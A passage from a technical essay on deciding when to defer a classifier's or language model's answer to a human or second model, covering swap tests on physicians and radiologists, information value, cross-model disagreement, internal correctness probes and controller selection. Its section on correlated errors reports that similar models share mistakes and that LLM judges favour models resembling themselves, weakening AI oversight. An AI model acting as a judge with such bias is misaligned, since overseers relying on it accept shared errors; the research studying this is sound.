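When there are many features, adding data brings matched cases closer together only slowly. The distance between them shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/d) for n cases and d continuous features, so with nine features, halving it takes 512 times as many cases. Alur and colleagues also have to assume that the expert's predictions have similar distributions for similar inputs, because no test of conditional independence works in full generality. They don't assume this about the outcomes.

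### Emergency physicians and a bleeding score

Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 patients seen at three American emergency departments for acute gastrointestinal bleeding between 2014 and 2018. The inputs were the nine patient characteristics used to calculate the Glasgow-Blatchford score, a standard risk score from 0 to 23. They include haemoglobin, blood pressure, pulse and whether the patient had fainted. The expert's prediction was the physician's decision to admit or discharge. The outcome was adverse if the patient needed an urgent intervention in hospital to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and was readmitted within 30 days.

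Physicians admitted 86% of patients, although only about 42% had an adverse outcome. Simple cutoffs on the score were more accurate:

| Rule | Patients admitted | Accuracy | Adverse outcomes admitted | Other patients discharged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Admit if score > 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Admit if score > 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
| Admit if score > 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

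A comparison of accuracy would therefore favour the score, but the swap test rejected the null hypothesis. The middle columns of the next table count the pairs in which a swap would change the number of errors. All pairs had identical inputs, except 265 of the 1,808 in the last row.

| Pairs | Physicians right about both | Physicians wrong about both | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 1 | 0.061 |
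| 250 | 12 | 1 | 0.003 |
| 500 | 21 | 2 | < 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 42 | 2 | < 0.001 |
| 1,808 | 66 | 4 | < 0.001 |

The p-value for 100 pairs depends on how ties are counted. The chance of being right about at least five of six pairs is 7/64, or 0.109, and counting only half of the ties lowers this to about 0.06. For 500 pairs or more, the choice makes no practical difference.

Among the first 1,000 pairs, only 44 affected the result. In 42 of those 44, the physicians had admitted the patient with the adverse outcome and discharged the other.

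Some of the physicians' additional information may have been in the hospital's records. The score converts haemoglobin and other measurements to coarse scales, while a physician can read the exact values. Alur and colleagues repeated the test with the exact values. Of 1,000 pairs, the physicians were right on 36 and wrong on 6, but none of the pairs had identical inputs, so the guarantee is weaker. Other relevant facts, such as whether a patient takes blood thinners, are not part of the score and may or may not be in the record. A positive result shows that the nine inputs are incomplete, and a hospital might also fix this by adding inputs.

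A more serious difficulty is that the decision to admit affects the outcome. For an admitted patient, an intervention in hospital counts as an adverse outcome. A discharged patient can have one only by dying or coming back, and the data include only readmissions for bleeding within the same hospital system. Suppose physicians admitted patients at random, and 40% of those admitted and 5% of those discharged had an adverse outcome. In pairs where only one patient was admitted and only one had an adverse outcome, the admitted patient would be the one with the adverse outcome 93% of the time, close to the 95% that Alur and colleagues observed. The 40% and 5% are invented, but the example shows that physicians with no private information could produce a similar result.

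Alur and colleagues argue that their data largely avoid the related problem of missing patient outcomes, because a specialist usually decides on the intervention and the records include readmissions. But they acknowledge that their method does not account for decisions that change the outcome. This limitation wouldn't matter in the tuberculosis example, because the doctor's reading doesn't change whether the patient is infected.

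### Groups that a class of models cannot tell apart

The swap test is of little use for films, since no two are identical and a small distance between pixels does not mean that two films are medically alike. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, replace matched pairs with larger groups. They first choose a class F of predictors, such as all neural networks with a certain design or a fixed list of existing models. A group S of inputs is α-indistinguishable if, for every predictor f in F,

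|Cov(f(X), Y | X in S)| ≤ α

The films in such a group can look very different from one another, as long as no predictor in F has more than a weak linear relationship with the outcome within the group.

A partition of the inputs is multicalibrated if every group in it meets this condition. Multicalibration extends the calibration requirement to a whole class of functions of the input. For a short list of models, Alur and colleagues form the groups by clustering cases on which every model gives nearly the same output. For a large class, they use a boosting algorithm that builds a predictor h from members of F. The algorithm stops when no member of F can reduce h's squared error much among cases with the same value of h, and each set of cases with the same value forms a group.

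Within each group, the hospital can fit a linear regression of the outcome on the doctor's prediction. The main theorem states that, for every f in F,

error of the regression + 4 Cov(Y, Ŷ)² ≤ error of f + 2α

where both errors are mean squared errors and everything refers to cases in the group. The proof has two steps. Because no f is closely related to the outcome within the group, its error can be at most 2α lower than that of a constant prediction, the group's average outcome. Adding the doctor's prediction to that constant lowers the error by Cov(Y, Ŷ)² / Var(Ŷ). A prediction between 0 and 1 has a variance of at most 1/4, so the reduction is at least 4 Cov(Y, Ŷ)².

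For example, suppose half of the patients in a group are ill and the doctor correctly diagnoses 70% of the ill and 70% of the healthy. The covariance between her diagnosis and the true condition is 0.35 − 0.25 = 0.10. Predicting 0.5 for every patient gives a squared error of 0.25, while predicting 0.7 when she diagnoses illness and 0.3 when she doesn't gives 0.21. The regression is guaranteed to beat every model in the class by at least 0.03 if α is 0.005, but the guaranteed improvement is zero if α is 0.02.

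The guarantee depends on the choice of F. If F contains only crude models, a doctor may seem to add information when she is only using a pattern in the film that those models cannot represent. A richer class tends to split the films into smaller groups and leave her less to add, though Alur and colleagues note that such partitions can be hard to find. A positive result for one class therefore implies a positive V only if the class comes close to the best predictor from X.

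### Radiologists and eight X-ray models

Alur and colleagues tested this on chest X-rays with eight models that a 2021 study had taken from a public competition's leaderboard, so the results do not apply to newer systems. The models were trained on 224,316 X-rays from 65,240 patients. The test set was 500 other X-rays, which eight radiologists checked for five conditions. The majority vote of five of them served as the truth, and the other three provided the expert predictions.

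For atelectasis, a partial or complete collapse of a lung, the radiologists and the models performed about equally well over the whole test set. The researchers then divided the X-rays into two groups according to the eight models' answers. In one group of 148 X-rays, all eight models answered "yes". The published percentages imply that 106 of these showed atelectasis and 42 did not.

| Reader | Atelectasis recognised (of 106) | Others cleared (of 42) | Errors |
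|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the eight models | 106 | 0 | 42 |
| Radiologist 1 | 89 | 18 | 41 |
| Radiologist 2 | 77 | 20 | 51 |
| Radiologist 3 | 99 | 8 | 41 |

Alur and colleagues compared the radiologists with the models using the Matthews correlation coefficient, the correlation between yes-or-no answers and the truth, and all three radiologists scored higher. The models gave every X-ray in the group the same answer, which makes their coefficient zero, so any reader with a positive correlation would beat them. Two radiologists made about as many errors as the models, and one made more.

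The grouping also ignores how confident the models were. Two X-rays with scores of 0.55 and 0.95 could both count as "yes", so a gate with access to the scores might separate cases that this analysis treats as indistinguishable.

For two other conditions, pleural effusion and consolidation, at least two radiologists did better than the models on a sizable minority of patients. Results for an enlarged heart and for fluid in the lungs looked similar, but there was too little data to be conclusive.

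These radiologists had only the X-ray, so they had no information that a perfect reader of the image would lack. The experiment shows how far the eight models fell short of such a reader, but it does not show that V is positive. The correct labels also came from other radiologists, and the three readers may have agreed with them partly because of shared training. Alur and colleagues regard the gain as a lower bound on what radiologists could add in practice, where they can also examine the patient.

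In their second experiment, people did have more information than the models. They looked at photographs of groups who had just tried to solve an escape-room puzzle and predicted whether each group had succeeded. The models received 33 features of each photograph, such as the number of people and their ages, but not the photograph itself. Alur and colleagues used the boosting algorithm with all decision trees up to five levels deep. The resulting predictor was right 72.2% of the time, compared with 67.3% for the best of four sets of participants, who had seen between zero and twelve solved examples beforehand. Even so, in all three groups of photographs the algorithm produced, the predictions of all four sets of participants were informative about the outcome.

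### Whether the information would change a decision

A correlation within a group does not show how much the information is worth. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, measure this for any decision with known payoffs. Let R(S) be the expected payoff of someone who has the signals S, knows how they relate to the outcome and always takes the best action. If D is one agent's decisions and Z a further signal, the agent-complementary information value of Z is

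R(D and Z) − R(D)

The second agent's decisions can replace Z, so the measure can show what a doctor adds to a model, or the reverse.

This has the same form as V, but its baseline is the agent's decision rather than the whole input. So a signal like the assistant's note, which only repeats what the film shows, can still add a lot to a yes-or-no answer. To estimate V with this method, the hospital would have to include the film in the baseline.

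To estimate the signal's value from records, Guo and colleagues train one algorithm to predict the outcome from the agent's decisions alone and another from those decisions and the signal. They find the best action under each prediction and average the difference in payoff. The predictions have to be calibrated, and the researchers recommend cross-validation because overfitting would distort the estimate. If people disagree about the payoffs, Guo and colleagues consider a family of them, a comparison related to Blackwell's ordering.

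The atelectasis counts show how much depends on the payoffs. The next table gives the lowest total loss that someone with the models' answers and one radiologist's reading could achieve on the 148 X-rays. In the middle column, both kinds of error count as 1. In the last column, a false alarm counts as 2, as it might if "yes" led to an invasive procedure.

| Information | Loss, equal weights | Loss, false alarms count double |
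|---|---|---|
| Models only | 42 | 84 |
| Models and radiologist 1 | 41 | 65 |
| Models and radiologist 2 | 42 | 73 |
| Models and radiologist 3 | 41 | 75 |

When misses and false alarms count equally, the second radiologist's readings have no value, although they correlate with the truth. Of the 49 X-rays on which she answered "no", 29 did show atelectasis, so the best answer is "yes" whatever she says. If false alarms count double, "no" becomes the better answer for those 49, and using her readings reduces the loss by 11. Similarly, a positive swap test doesn't show that V is above zero, because V can be zero even if the expert has information beyond the input.

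The reduction in losses also has to exceed the fee for the readings. With equal weights, the first radiologist prevents one error in 148 readings, so her fee per reading would have to be below 0.7% of the loss from an error. With double weight on false alarms, each reading is worth up to 19/148, or about 13%, of the loss from a missed case. The hospital can limit the expense by asking her only when all eight models answer "yes", because it has their answers before it has to decide whether to ask her.

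Guo and colleagues also define an instance-level value, the expected gain from one particular outcome of the signal. In the example with double weights, a "yes" from the first radiologist has a value of zero because it doesn't change the answer. All of the gain comes from the 35 X-rays on which she answers "no", and it averages 19/35, or about 0.54, per X-ray.

### When people see the model's answer

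The swap test and these calculations use recorded predictions, but the information in a doctor's independent reading may disappear once she knows the model's answer. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, cited by Guo and colleagues, found that people working with AI systems do worse on average than the better of the two alone. *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration* (Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues, 2025) reports that people often misjudge how their own ability compares with the system's, and that some begin to follow its advice even when that advice is wrong. The language-model judge that chose between circuit designs did something similar when it saw the test results before deciding.

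Hemmer and colleagues studied people who had information the model lacked. They trained a model to predict property prices from a table of data. Participants saw its estimate and could look at a photograph of the property before giving a final estimate. The photograph increased both the potential gain from working together and the gain the teams achieved, and the teams did better than either the people or the model alone. In a second experiment, on image classification, people and models differed in their abilities, and teams could again do better than either alone.

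The researchers divide the potential gain into an inherent part and a collaborative part. Suppose the model values one house 10,000 euros too low and another 50,000 too low, while a person values them 40,000 and 20,000 too high. Each is off by 30,000 on average. Using the better estimate for each house would reduce the average error to 15,000, and this reduction is the inherent part. Each true price lies between the two estimates, so combining them well could also remove the remaining 15,000, which is the collaborative part.

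The inherent part is not evidence of private information. If a model answers 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, a coin toss will be right on about 10 of the 20 that the model gets wrong. By this measure the inherent potential is 10 errors, but a coin toss contains no information about which answers are wrong, so no gate could use it to avoid those errors. The swap test would distinguish a coin toss from an informed expert. The property teams' gain is stronger evidence, because people had to use the photograph without knowing the true price.

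Guo and colleagues tested whether their measure predicts such gains. In an online experiment, people made decisions with and without help from AI models. They improved more over working alone when the model had more information that their own decisions lacked. The researchers also tested a new explanation based on SHAP, a common method that divides a model's prediction into contributions from each feature. Their version shows how the features affect the value that a prediction adds to the person's own judgement. People who saw this explanation together with the standard SHAP explanation improved more than those who saw only the standard one or no explanation. The researchers also demonstrated the framework on diagnosing chest X-rays and detecting deepfakes, which are realistic videos made or altered with AI.

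A hospital can repeat the swap test after it starts showing doctors the classifier's answer. If that answer depends only on the input, it is the same for patients with identical inputs, so it cannot explain why a doctor treats them differently. But the test can still be positive after a doctor's readings have become less useful. Suppose the first radiologist, after seeing that all eight models had answered "yes", changed a random half of her "no" readings to "yes". Her remaining "no" readings would be as reliable as before, and with enough data the test would still detect her information. But with double weight on false alarms, the expected saving on the 148 X-rays would fall from 19 to 9.5.

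## Checks computed from the same input

A hospital could compute some of the signals it adds to its gate from the film itself. It could run a second classifier on the film, measure how blurred the image is, or extract any printed text. Unlike a blood test, these checks use only information already in the film.

### The data-processing inequality

Let Z = g(X, W), where g is a fixed function and W is random noise unrelated to the patient or the classifier. For a given film x, Z varies only with W, so Z is independent of C given X, and V is zero at every deferral cost.

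This follows the same logic as the data-processing inequality, I(Z; C) ≤ I(X; C), under which processing an observation X into Z cannot increase its information about another variable C. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, prove the matching result for accuracy. With two classes, the best possible classifier of the processed data makes at least as many errors as the best possible classifier of the raw data.

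The noise must be unrelated to correctness. Language model output is often partly random, so the same prompt can produce a right answer one time and a wrong one the next. A check computed from the answer then uses information that the prompt lacks. For such models, X must represent both the prompt and the answer.

A zero V does not make a check useless to every gate. Take the assistant who notes whether each film is clear or murky, and suppose that the film shows nothing else about the classifier's errors. At c = 0.15 the best losses in her clinic are:

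| What the gate has | Loss |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the individual film | 0.150 |
| The assistant's note | 0.140 |
| The film, with or without the note | 0.125 |
| The film and the strong blood test | 0.091 |

The note lowers the gate's loss by 0.01 when the gate has no other information about clarity. But the blood test can bring the loss below 0.125, which no check of the film can do.

### Why such checks still help

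Most real gates are well above that floor. Many use only a few features, such as the classifier's confidence, and can gain from a check that summarises the rest of the film.

A gate can also be too simple in form. Suppose the classifier errs exactly when two yes-or-no features of the film differ, and all four combinations are equally common. A gate that compares a weighted sum of the two features with a threshold cannot defer only the two combinations where the classifier errs. At c = 0.15, its best option is to accept one error-free combination and defer the other three, for a loss of 0.1125. A check that reports whether the features differ reduces the loss to 0.075 using only the same two features.

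Even a gate of the right form has to learn from a limited number of records. Turgeman and Tirer study this problem for a classifier that sorts points in d dimensions into two equally common classes. The points in each class scatter around their class average by the same amount in every direction. If both averages were known, the best rule would be to assign each point to the nearer one. Their classifier applies this rule to averages estimated from N labelled examples per class, so it approaches the optimum as N grows.

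The processing step reduces the d dimensions to k while preserving the full distance between the two averages. It discards only directions in which the classes do not differ, and which therefore add nothing but estimation error. Let S be the squared distance from the midpoint to either average, divided by the variance in each direction. The error rate before processing is approximately

Q(√S / √(1 + (1 + d/(2S))/N + d/(4SN²)))

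where Q(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds t. After processing, k takes the place of d. This lowers the approximate error rate for every finite N. For S = 2.25 and a reduction from 2,000 dimensions to 1,000, the formula gives:

| Labelled examples per class | Error rate before | Error rate after |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 26.1% | 20.2% |
| 5,000 | 7.5% | 7.1% |
| Unlimited | 6.7% | 6.7% |

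The theorem concerns this approximation, which is accurate when both d and k are large. The processing step adds no information about any individual point, but choosing the right directions requires knowledge of the data as a whole. Turgeman and Tirer show that an algorithm can learn these directions from enough unlabelled examples.

They then added noise to CIFAR-10, the ten-class version of CIFAR-100, and trained a standard image classifier on the noisy pictures, either directly or after a second network had removed some of the noise. Denoising lowered the error rate. As the number of training images increased, the relative improvement first grew and then shrank, as in the theory. The denoiser was trained on 15,000 clean images outside the classifier's training set, so it added outside information about what pictures look like. Results were similar with a denoiser trained without clean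 images, and in an experiment on Mini-ImageNet, a set of photographs in a hundred classes, where a network trained without labels compressed each noisy picture to 256 numbers.

A gate faces the same problem when it learns to predict C from a few hundred past films. A hospital can test whether the check only makes up for scarce records by retraining its gate on increasingly large sets, with and without the check. If so, the check's contribution should shrink towards zero as the sets grow, whereas the part of a blood test's contribution that reflects a positive V will remain.

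### A second model with different knowledge

Suppose a language model answers that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942. A second model may give 1942 a low probability because its weights encode the correct date, 1941, and the first model's weights do not. But the second model's weights are the same for every question, so they are part of the function g. Its output still depends only on the prompt, the answer and perhaps sampling noise, so the inequality applies.

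For such questions, however, a V of zero means very little. The question and the answer together determine whether the answer is right, so some function of X makes no errors. L(X) is then zero, and no signal can have a positive V. Even an encyclopaedia would have a V of zero, because looking up the entry is also a fixed function of the question. A more useful baseline is the best gate that someone could build from the available models and records.

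A second model can add general knowledge, such as when a war began or what early tuberculosis looks like on an X-ray, but better training could have given the first model the same knowledge. No amount of training would let either model tell from an X-ray whether a particular patient has an infection that leaves no mark on it.

### Disagreement between two models

Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, tested how well a second model flags a first model's errors without any labelled data. The first model, the generator, always picks its most probable next token (a word or part of a word). The second model, the verifier, then reads the prompt and the answer in a single pass and writes nothing. The pass yields the probability p that the verifier assigns to each token of the answer, given everything before it. For an answer of T tokens, the cross-model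 perplexity is

CMP = exp(−(1/T) × the sum of log p over the T tokens)

If the verifier assigns probabilities of 0.5 and 0.02 to a two-token answer, CMP is 1/√(0.5 × 0.02) = 10. Cross-model entropy (CME), computed from the same pass, measures how widely the verifier spreads its probability at each position, regardless of which token the generator chose there.

Gorbett and Jana paired seven open models, ranging from 270 million to 8 billion parameters, so that the verifier was always at least as accurate as the generator. Some pairs had a small generator and a large verifier, and others had two models of similar size from different developers. The next table gives the mean AUROC for detecting the generator's errors, over 14 or 15 pairs per benchmark.

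| Benchmark | Generator's own entropy | Generator's own perplexity | CMP | CME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (multiple choice) | 0.595 | 0.607 | 0.727 | 0.625 |
| TriviaQA, with a passage to read | 0.732 | 0.658 | 0.656 | 0.743 |
| TriviaQA, from memory | 0.779 | 0.687 | 0.750 | 0.738 |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 0.584 | 0.533 | 0.623 | 0.621 |

Both cross-model scores beat the generator's own uncertainty on MMLU and GSM8K, but the generator's entropy did best when TriviaQA questions were answered from memory. The paper's abstract nevertheless claims that both scores beat the generator's own uncertainty across the benchmarks.

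Individual results also vary widely around the averages. When Qwen-7B checked OLMo-7B on MMLU, CMP scored 0.896, while OLMo's own entropy was at chance (0.503). When Qwen-7B checked Mistral-7B on TriviaQA with a passage, CMP scored 0.421, worse than chance, while Mistral's own entropy scored 0.847. Gorbett and Jana attribute this failure to the two models having similar gaps in their knowledge. That may not fully explain it, because Mistral's perplexity on its own answers scored only 0.301 in the same test, while CME from the same verifier scored 0.766. Perplexity also rises when wording is unexpected, which could have distorted both perplexity scores.

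On TriviaQA with a passage, CMP worked better when the verifier was much more accurate than the generator. On MMLU, the accuracy gap had no clear effect, and the best result came from two models of the same size. Gorbett and Jana conclude that different training is enough for a useful check on multiple-choice questions.

They also used the scores as gates that pass a question to the verifier when the score is high. They measured the share of the accuracy gap between the two models that routing closes, averaged over all deferral rates. Random routing scores 0.5 by their formula, although they describe it as scoring 0. The generator's entropy therefore did little better than chance on MMLU, at 0.546, compared with 0.803 for CMP. These averages leave out model pairs with nearly equal accuracy. On TriviaQA from memory, CMP routed better than the generator's entropy, at 0.681 against 0.626, even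 though it was slightly worse at detecting errors. The deferral rule for a fallible expert explains how this can happen. Entropy indicates only how likely the generator is to be wrong, whereas a high CMP also indicates that the verifier would probably give a different answer.

CMP had a routing score of 1.155 with Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on GSM8K. A score above 1 means that accuracy, averaged over the deferral rates, was higher than the stronger model's accuracy alone. Two models that read the same prompt can therefore complement each other in practice, although the inequality rules out any gain over an ideal gate.

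A simpler check has the verifier answer the question and compares its answer with the generator's. This check had a higher mean AUROC than CMP on all four benchmarks, and the gap was large on GSM8K (0.898 against 0.623). It takes more compute because the verifier must generate a full answer, though on multiple-choice questions that answer is a single token. Asking the verifier directly whether the generator's answer was right did barely better than chance on three of the four benchmarks.

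### Correctness signals inside the model

A check can also read the first model's internal activity. Liu, Tang and Tung (2026), in *Locating Answer-Correctness Signals in Frozen Large Language Models*, looked for signs of correctness in four kinds of data from the pass in which Qwen3.5-9B produced its answer:

- hidden states, the lists of numbers that represent each token at one layer of the network;
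- token probabilities, including the entropy and the margin between the two most probable tokens;
- residual-stream contributions, which measure how much each layer's components add to the running representation and how far they push it towards the chosen token;
- attention, the weights with which each token draws on earlier ones.

The model answered each question once from memory and once with passages to read. Liu and colleagues trained a small detector network for each of the 15 possible combinations of the four signals, using 30,000 questions that require several facts. They then added detectors one at a time, keeping whichever most improved the joint prediction on separate validation data, until the improvement became negligible. For answers from memory, they ended up with three detectors, all of which used hidden states. One also used residual contributions, another also used attention,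 and the third also used both attention and token probabilities.

The table gives AUROCs for the training datasets' own test questions and for two datasets that played no part in training.

| Detector | Memory: test | Memory: Natural Questions | Memory: TriviaQA | Passages: test | Passages: Natural Questions | Passages: TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states only | 0.834 | 0.795 | 0.859 | 0.929 | 0.880 | 0.910 |
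| All four signals in one network | 0.839 | 0.813 | 0.870 | 0.927 | 0.877 | 0.922 |
| Three selected networks | 0.839 | 0.814 | 0.874 | 0.932 | 0.896 | 0.930 |

Hidden states alone came close to the best result in every case. The best single network used three signals, and adding the last one did not help. Liu and colleagues suggest that a strong signal can dominate a network trained on all the signals at once, which then makes little use of the weaker ones. Combining several smaller networks preserves more of the information in the weaker signals. Removing one weak signal at a time from a trained detector changed only a few per cent of its decisions, mostly where the other signals had left it undecided.

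They also report that each weaker signal correctly classified between a third and a half of the answers that the hidden-state detector got wrong, and take this as evidence that the signals complement each other. But a coin toss would classify about half of those answers correctly, so this result alone does not show that the weaker signals add anything. The AUROC gains on new datasets are better evidence, but they are 0.02 or less.

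All four signals are functions of the prompt and the answer, so an ideal gate that reads the text would gain nothing from them. To compare them with real text-reading gates, Liu and colleagues trained classifiers on the question, the answer and any passage. On familiar datasets, these classifiers came within a few points of the three selected networks. On Natural Questions and TriviaQA with passages, a text classifier with 110 million parameters fell to an AUROC in the low 0.60s, although it was far larger than the detectors that read the model's internal signals. Hidden states may have an advantage for the same reason as Turgeman and Tirer's denoiser, because the network that computes them has already learned from far more text than the 30,000 labelled questions contain.

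Samples of the model's own answers can be a better signal on easy questions. Qwen3.5-9B answered 71% of the TriviaQA questions correctly from memory. On TriviaQA, a method that draws ten extra answers and measures how much they agree scored 0.921, compared with 0.874 for the selected networks.

### Correlated errors

A second model is a poor check if it makes the same mistakes as the first. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both get wrong. It used the published answers of 71 models on the Helm leaderboard and 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard. On Helm, two models chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options,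 they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

Suppose a gate defers whenever two models disagree, and the second model is wrong on half of the questions that the first gets wrong. If the models give the same wrong answer on 60% of the questions they both get wrong, the gate misses 30% of the first model's errors. If they chose among the wrong options at random, it would miss 17%.

Models from the same company, or with the same architecture, tended to agree more on their errors. More accurate models also tended to agree more, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and architecture. For two Helm models from different companies, their regression implies an agreement on errors of about 0.52 if both are one standard deviation less accurate than average and 0.74 if both are one standard deviation more accurate. Even two models from different companies, Google and Writer,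 with no publicly stated connection, chose the same option on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

Random choice is a low baseline, since many questions have one wrong option that is more tempting than the others. Accurate models also fail mainly on hard questions, where tempting options may be more common, which could explain part of the trend. A gate that relies on disagreement misses a shared error whatever its cause.

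Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from a measure called error consistency. Let c_obs be the share of questions on which two models are both right or both wrong, and let c_exp be the share expected if their errors were independent. For accuracies a and b, c_exp = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b), and error consistency is

(c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

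Two models that are each 90% accurate would match on 82% of questions by chance. If they match on 91%, their error consistency is 0.09/0.18 = 0.5. The measure counts two different wrong answers as a match, which would be misleading for a gate based on disagreement. Goel and colleagues therefore replace c_obs with the probability that the two models choose the same option, computed from the probabilities they assign to every option, and adjust c_exp accordingly. Their measure, CAPA, is zero for independent models and rises as the models' mistakes become more alike.

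They found that mistakes become more similar as models become more capable, as Kim and colleagues also did. Both studies date from the first half of 2025, so they cannot show whether the trend has continued in the much stronger models of 2026. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (Sethi, 2026) reports that a later audit by Ding (2026) found agreement between answers to be least reliable as a sign of correctness in overconfident frontier models.

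Similar errors also distort a model's judgement of other models' answers. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark answers to 8,707 questions without a reference solution. Every judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it, even when the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B was right 41% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 51%. A gate that relies on such a judge's approval without discounting it will accept too many of the errors that the judge shares with the model it marks, and multiplying the odds from several similar judges would double count their evidence.

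### Detecting an error and correcting it

Detection is enough when a flagged case goes to a reliable doctor. Many automatic systems instead replace the answer with another from the same model or a similar one, and the replacement can be just as wrong. Sethi separates the two steps with a short calculation. Among flagged answers, let e be the share that are wrong, r the share of those wrong answers that the replacement puts right, and h the share of the right ones that it spoils. The gain in accuracy per flagged answer is

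er − (1 − e)h

For example, if a gate flags 20 answers of which 16 are wrong, and the replacements repair 4 and spoil 2, the gain is 2/20 = 0.1. Replacing answers is worthwhile only if this gain exceeds the cost of a replacement. The gain equals the error rate of the flagged answers minus that of their replacements, so this condition is the deferral rule for a fallible expert, averaged over the flagged cases. A score that flags every error and nothing else has an AUROC of 1, but if every replacement is also wrong, r is zero and replacing answers adds cost without any gain. Correlated errors make this outcome more likely, because the replacement then tends to fail on the questions the first answer got wrong.

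Sethi looked for this pattern in a simulated household where Qwen2.5-3B had to complete tasks by text commands. A verifier re-prompted the model for each decision in three different wordings. If fewer than half of the replies matched the original decision, the verifier replaced it with a new sample. In a run of 30 tasks, average agreement separated successes from failures with an AUROC of 0.990, yet the model completed the same 11 tasks with the verifier as without it. In a larger run, the model succeeded in 33 of 90 attempts with or without the verifier, which multiplied the number of model calls by 4.3.

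These results show that a strong warning signal can fail to bring any improvement, but they do not show why. Sethi has no record of how often the verifier replaced a decision in these runs. The verifier may have replaced bad decisions with equally bad ones, or it may rarely have acted.

A second experiment recorded every replacement. A larger model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, answered 60 arithmetic questions from GSM8K and got 4 wrong. None of the three gates that could replace an answer did. Even a perfect gate could not have produced a significant result, because it could have corrected at most four answers. Four corrections and no new errors would give a p-value of 0.125 in a paired test, which needs six changes in the same direction to reach the 0.05 level.

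Sethi also drew one independent replacement for each of the 60 answers. At a fixed threshold, two of the agreement scores flagged two answers each, and a third flagged one. Each gate would have corrected the same single error without making any correct answer wrong, but the model had given different replies to identical requests for that answer. The formula implies that an equally wrong replacement is possible, but Sethi's data do not show how common it is.

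A replacement answer is more likely to be right if the model can use information it lacked on the first attempt. Liu and colleagues used their detectors to control a system that first has the model answer from memory. The system keeps that answer if its estimated probability of being right is at least 0.6. Otherwise it fetches passages from Wikipedia, has the model answer again and scores the new answer, for up to four rounds. If no answer reaches the threshold, it returns the highest-scoring one. Averaged over six datasets, this system matched the reference answers more often than the other retrieval methods they tried, and it generated fewer than four answers per question. On the two hardest datasets, a method that generated more than thirteen answers per question did better.

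## Experiments with prior-gated controllers

A hospital that has both the film and the blood test can train one gate on the two together. A simpler option is a prior-gated controller, which accepts the classifier's answer if the blood test strongly supports it, sends the film to the doctor if the test strongly contradicts it, and otherwise uses the existing gate, which sees only the film. In *A Regime Theory of Controller Class Selection for LLM Action Decisions*, Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2026) compare prior-gated controllers with three simpler kinds and ask which kind a given amount of data can support.

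Their controllers can have more than two actions. For example, a language model could answer directly, gather context first, pass the question to a stronger model or abstain. In most of their tests, the loss of an action is the sum of penalties for a wrong answer, claims that the evidence does not support and the computation used.

### Four classes of controller

- A fixed action treats every case alike, for example by accepting all the classifier's answers.
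- A partition router sorts cases into a few groups and uses one action per group. A hospital might accept films from its new scanner and defer those from the old one.
- A per-case controller is a learned function of each case's features, such as the classifier's confidence and the sharpness of the film.
- A prior-gated controller follows a fixed rule when a side signal is confident. Otherwise it passes the case to a fallback from one of the other three classes, and the fallback cannot see the signal.

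Jiang and colleagues define the classes so that each contains the one before it. For instance, a partition router that uses the same action for every group is a fixed action. The lowest possible risk therefore can only fall or stay the same from one class to the next.

But the hospital has to choose the rule that looked best on a limited number of records, which may not be the best rule in its class. Suppose the classifier misreads 10% of films of every kind and c is 0.15, so the best policy is to accept everything, at a loss of 0.10. The hospital divides its films into many groups with five past records each and defers every group whose observed error rate exceeds 15%. One error in five records is enough to defer a group, and 41% of the groups will have at least one by chance. The expected loss is 0.59 × 0.10 + 0.41 × 0.15 = 0.12. With 100 records per group, only 4% of the groups exceed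 15% by chance, and the loss is 0.102. The group-by-group rule could have matched accepting everything, but training it on limited records made it worse.

Jiang and colleagues looked for this effect on four datasets, using cross-validation, in which each controller is tested on cases it was not trained on. The table shows the lowest average loss in each class. Losses can exceed 1 because the penalties add up.

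| Dataset | Cases | Fixed action | Partition router | Per-case controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMS-Spam (text messages) | 1,114 | 0.0590 | 0.0590 | 0.0591 |
| HallusionBench (misleading images) | 920 | 1.0000 | 0.9093 | 0.8970 |
| A-OKVQA (photographs and general knowledge) | 1,145 | 0.4138 | 0.3902 | 0.3805 |
| FOLIO (logic problems) | 203 | 0.7520 | 0.7195 | 0.7546 |

The spam filter was already right on 99.1% of messages, so there was almost no room for improvement. On FOLIO, the smallest dataset, the partition router performed best, and the per-case controller did slightly worse than a fixed action.

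The choice of algorithm mattered as much as the class, however, so a rule's class is only a rough guide to how much data it needs. The partition router in the table groups the logic problems by clustering. A partition router that used a shallow decision tree instead had a loss of 0.7981, worse than both the fixed action and the best per-case controller. On A-OKVQA, the same kind of tree had a loss of 0.3742, slightly better than the per-case controller in the table.

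### The sample-size threshold

Jiang and colleagues explain the FOLIO result with a formula for the number of cases at which a per-case controller becomes "viable". They derive it for a controller that ranks cases by a score, uses the model's answer on the highest-ranked ones and rejects the rest. Rejecting means using a fallback, such as abstention. The formula is

n = 2α(1 − α) log(2/δ) / (qβ²)

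- q is the share of cases that the controller rejects.
- α is the score's AUROC for telling the model's right answers from its wrong ones.
- β is the margin α − α_min, where α_min is the error rate among the rejected cases at which rejecting them breaks even.
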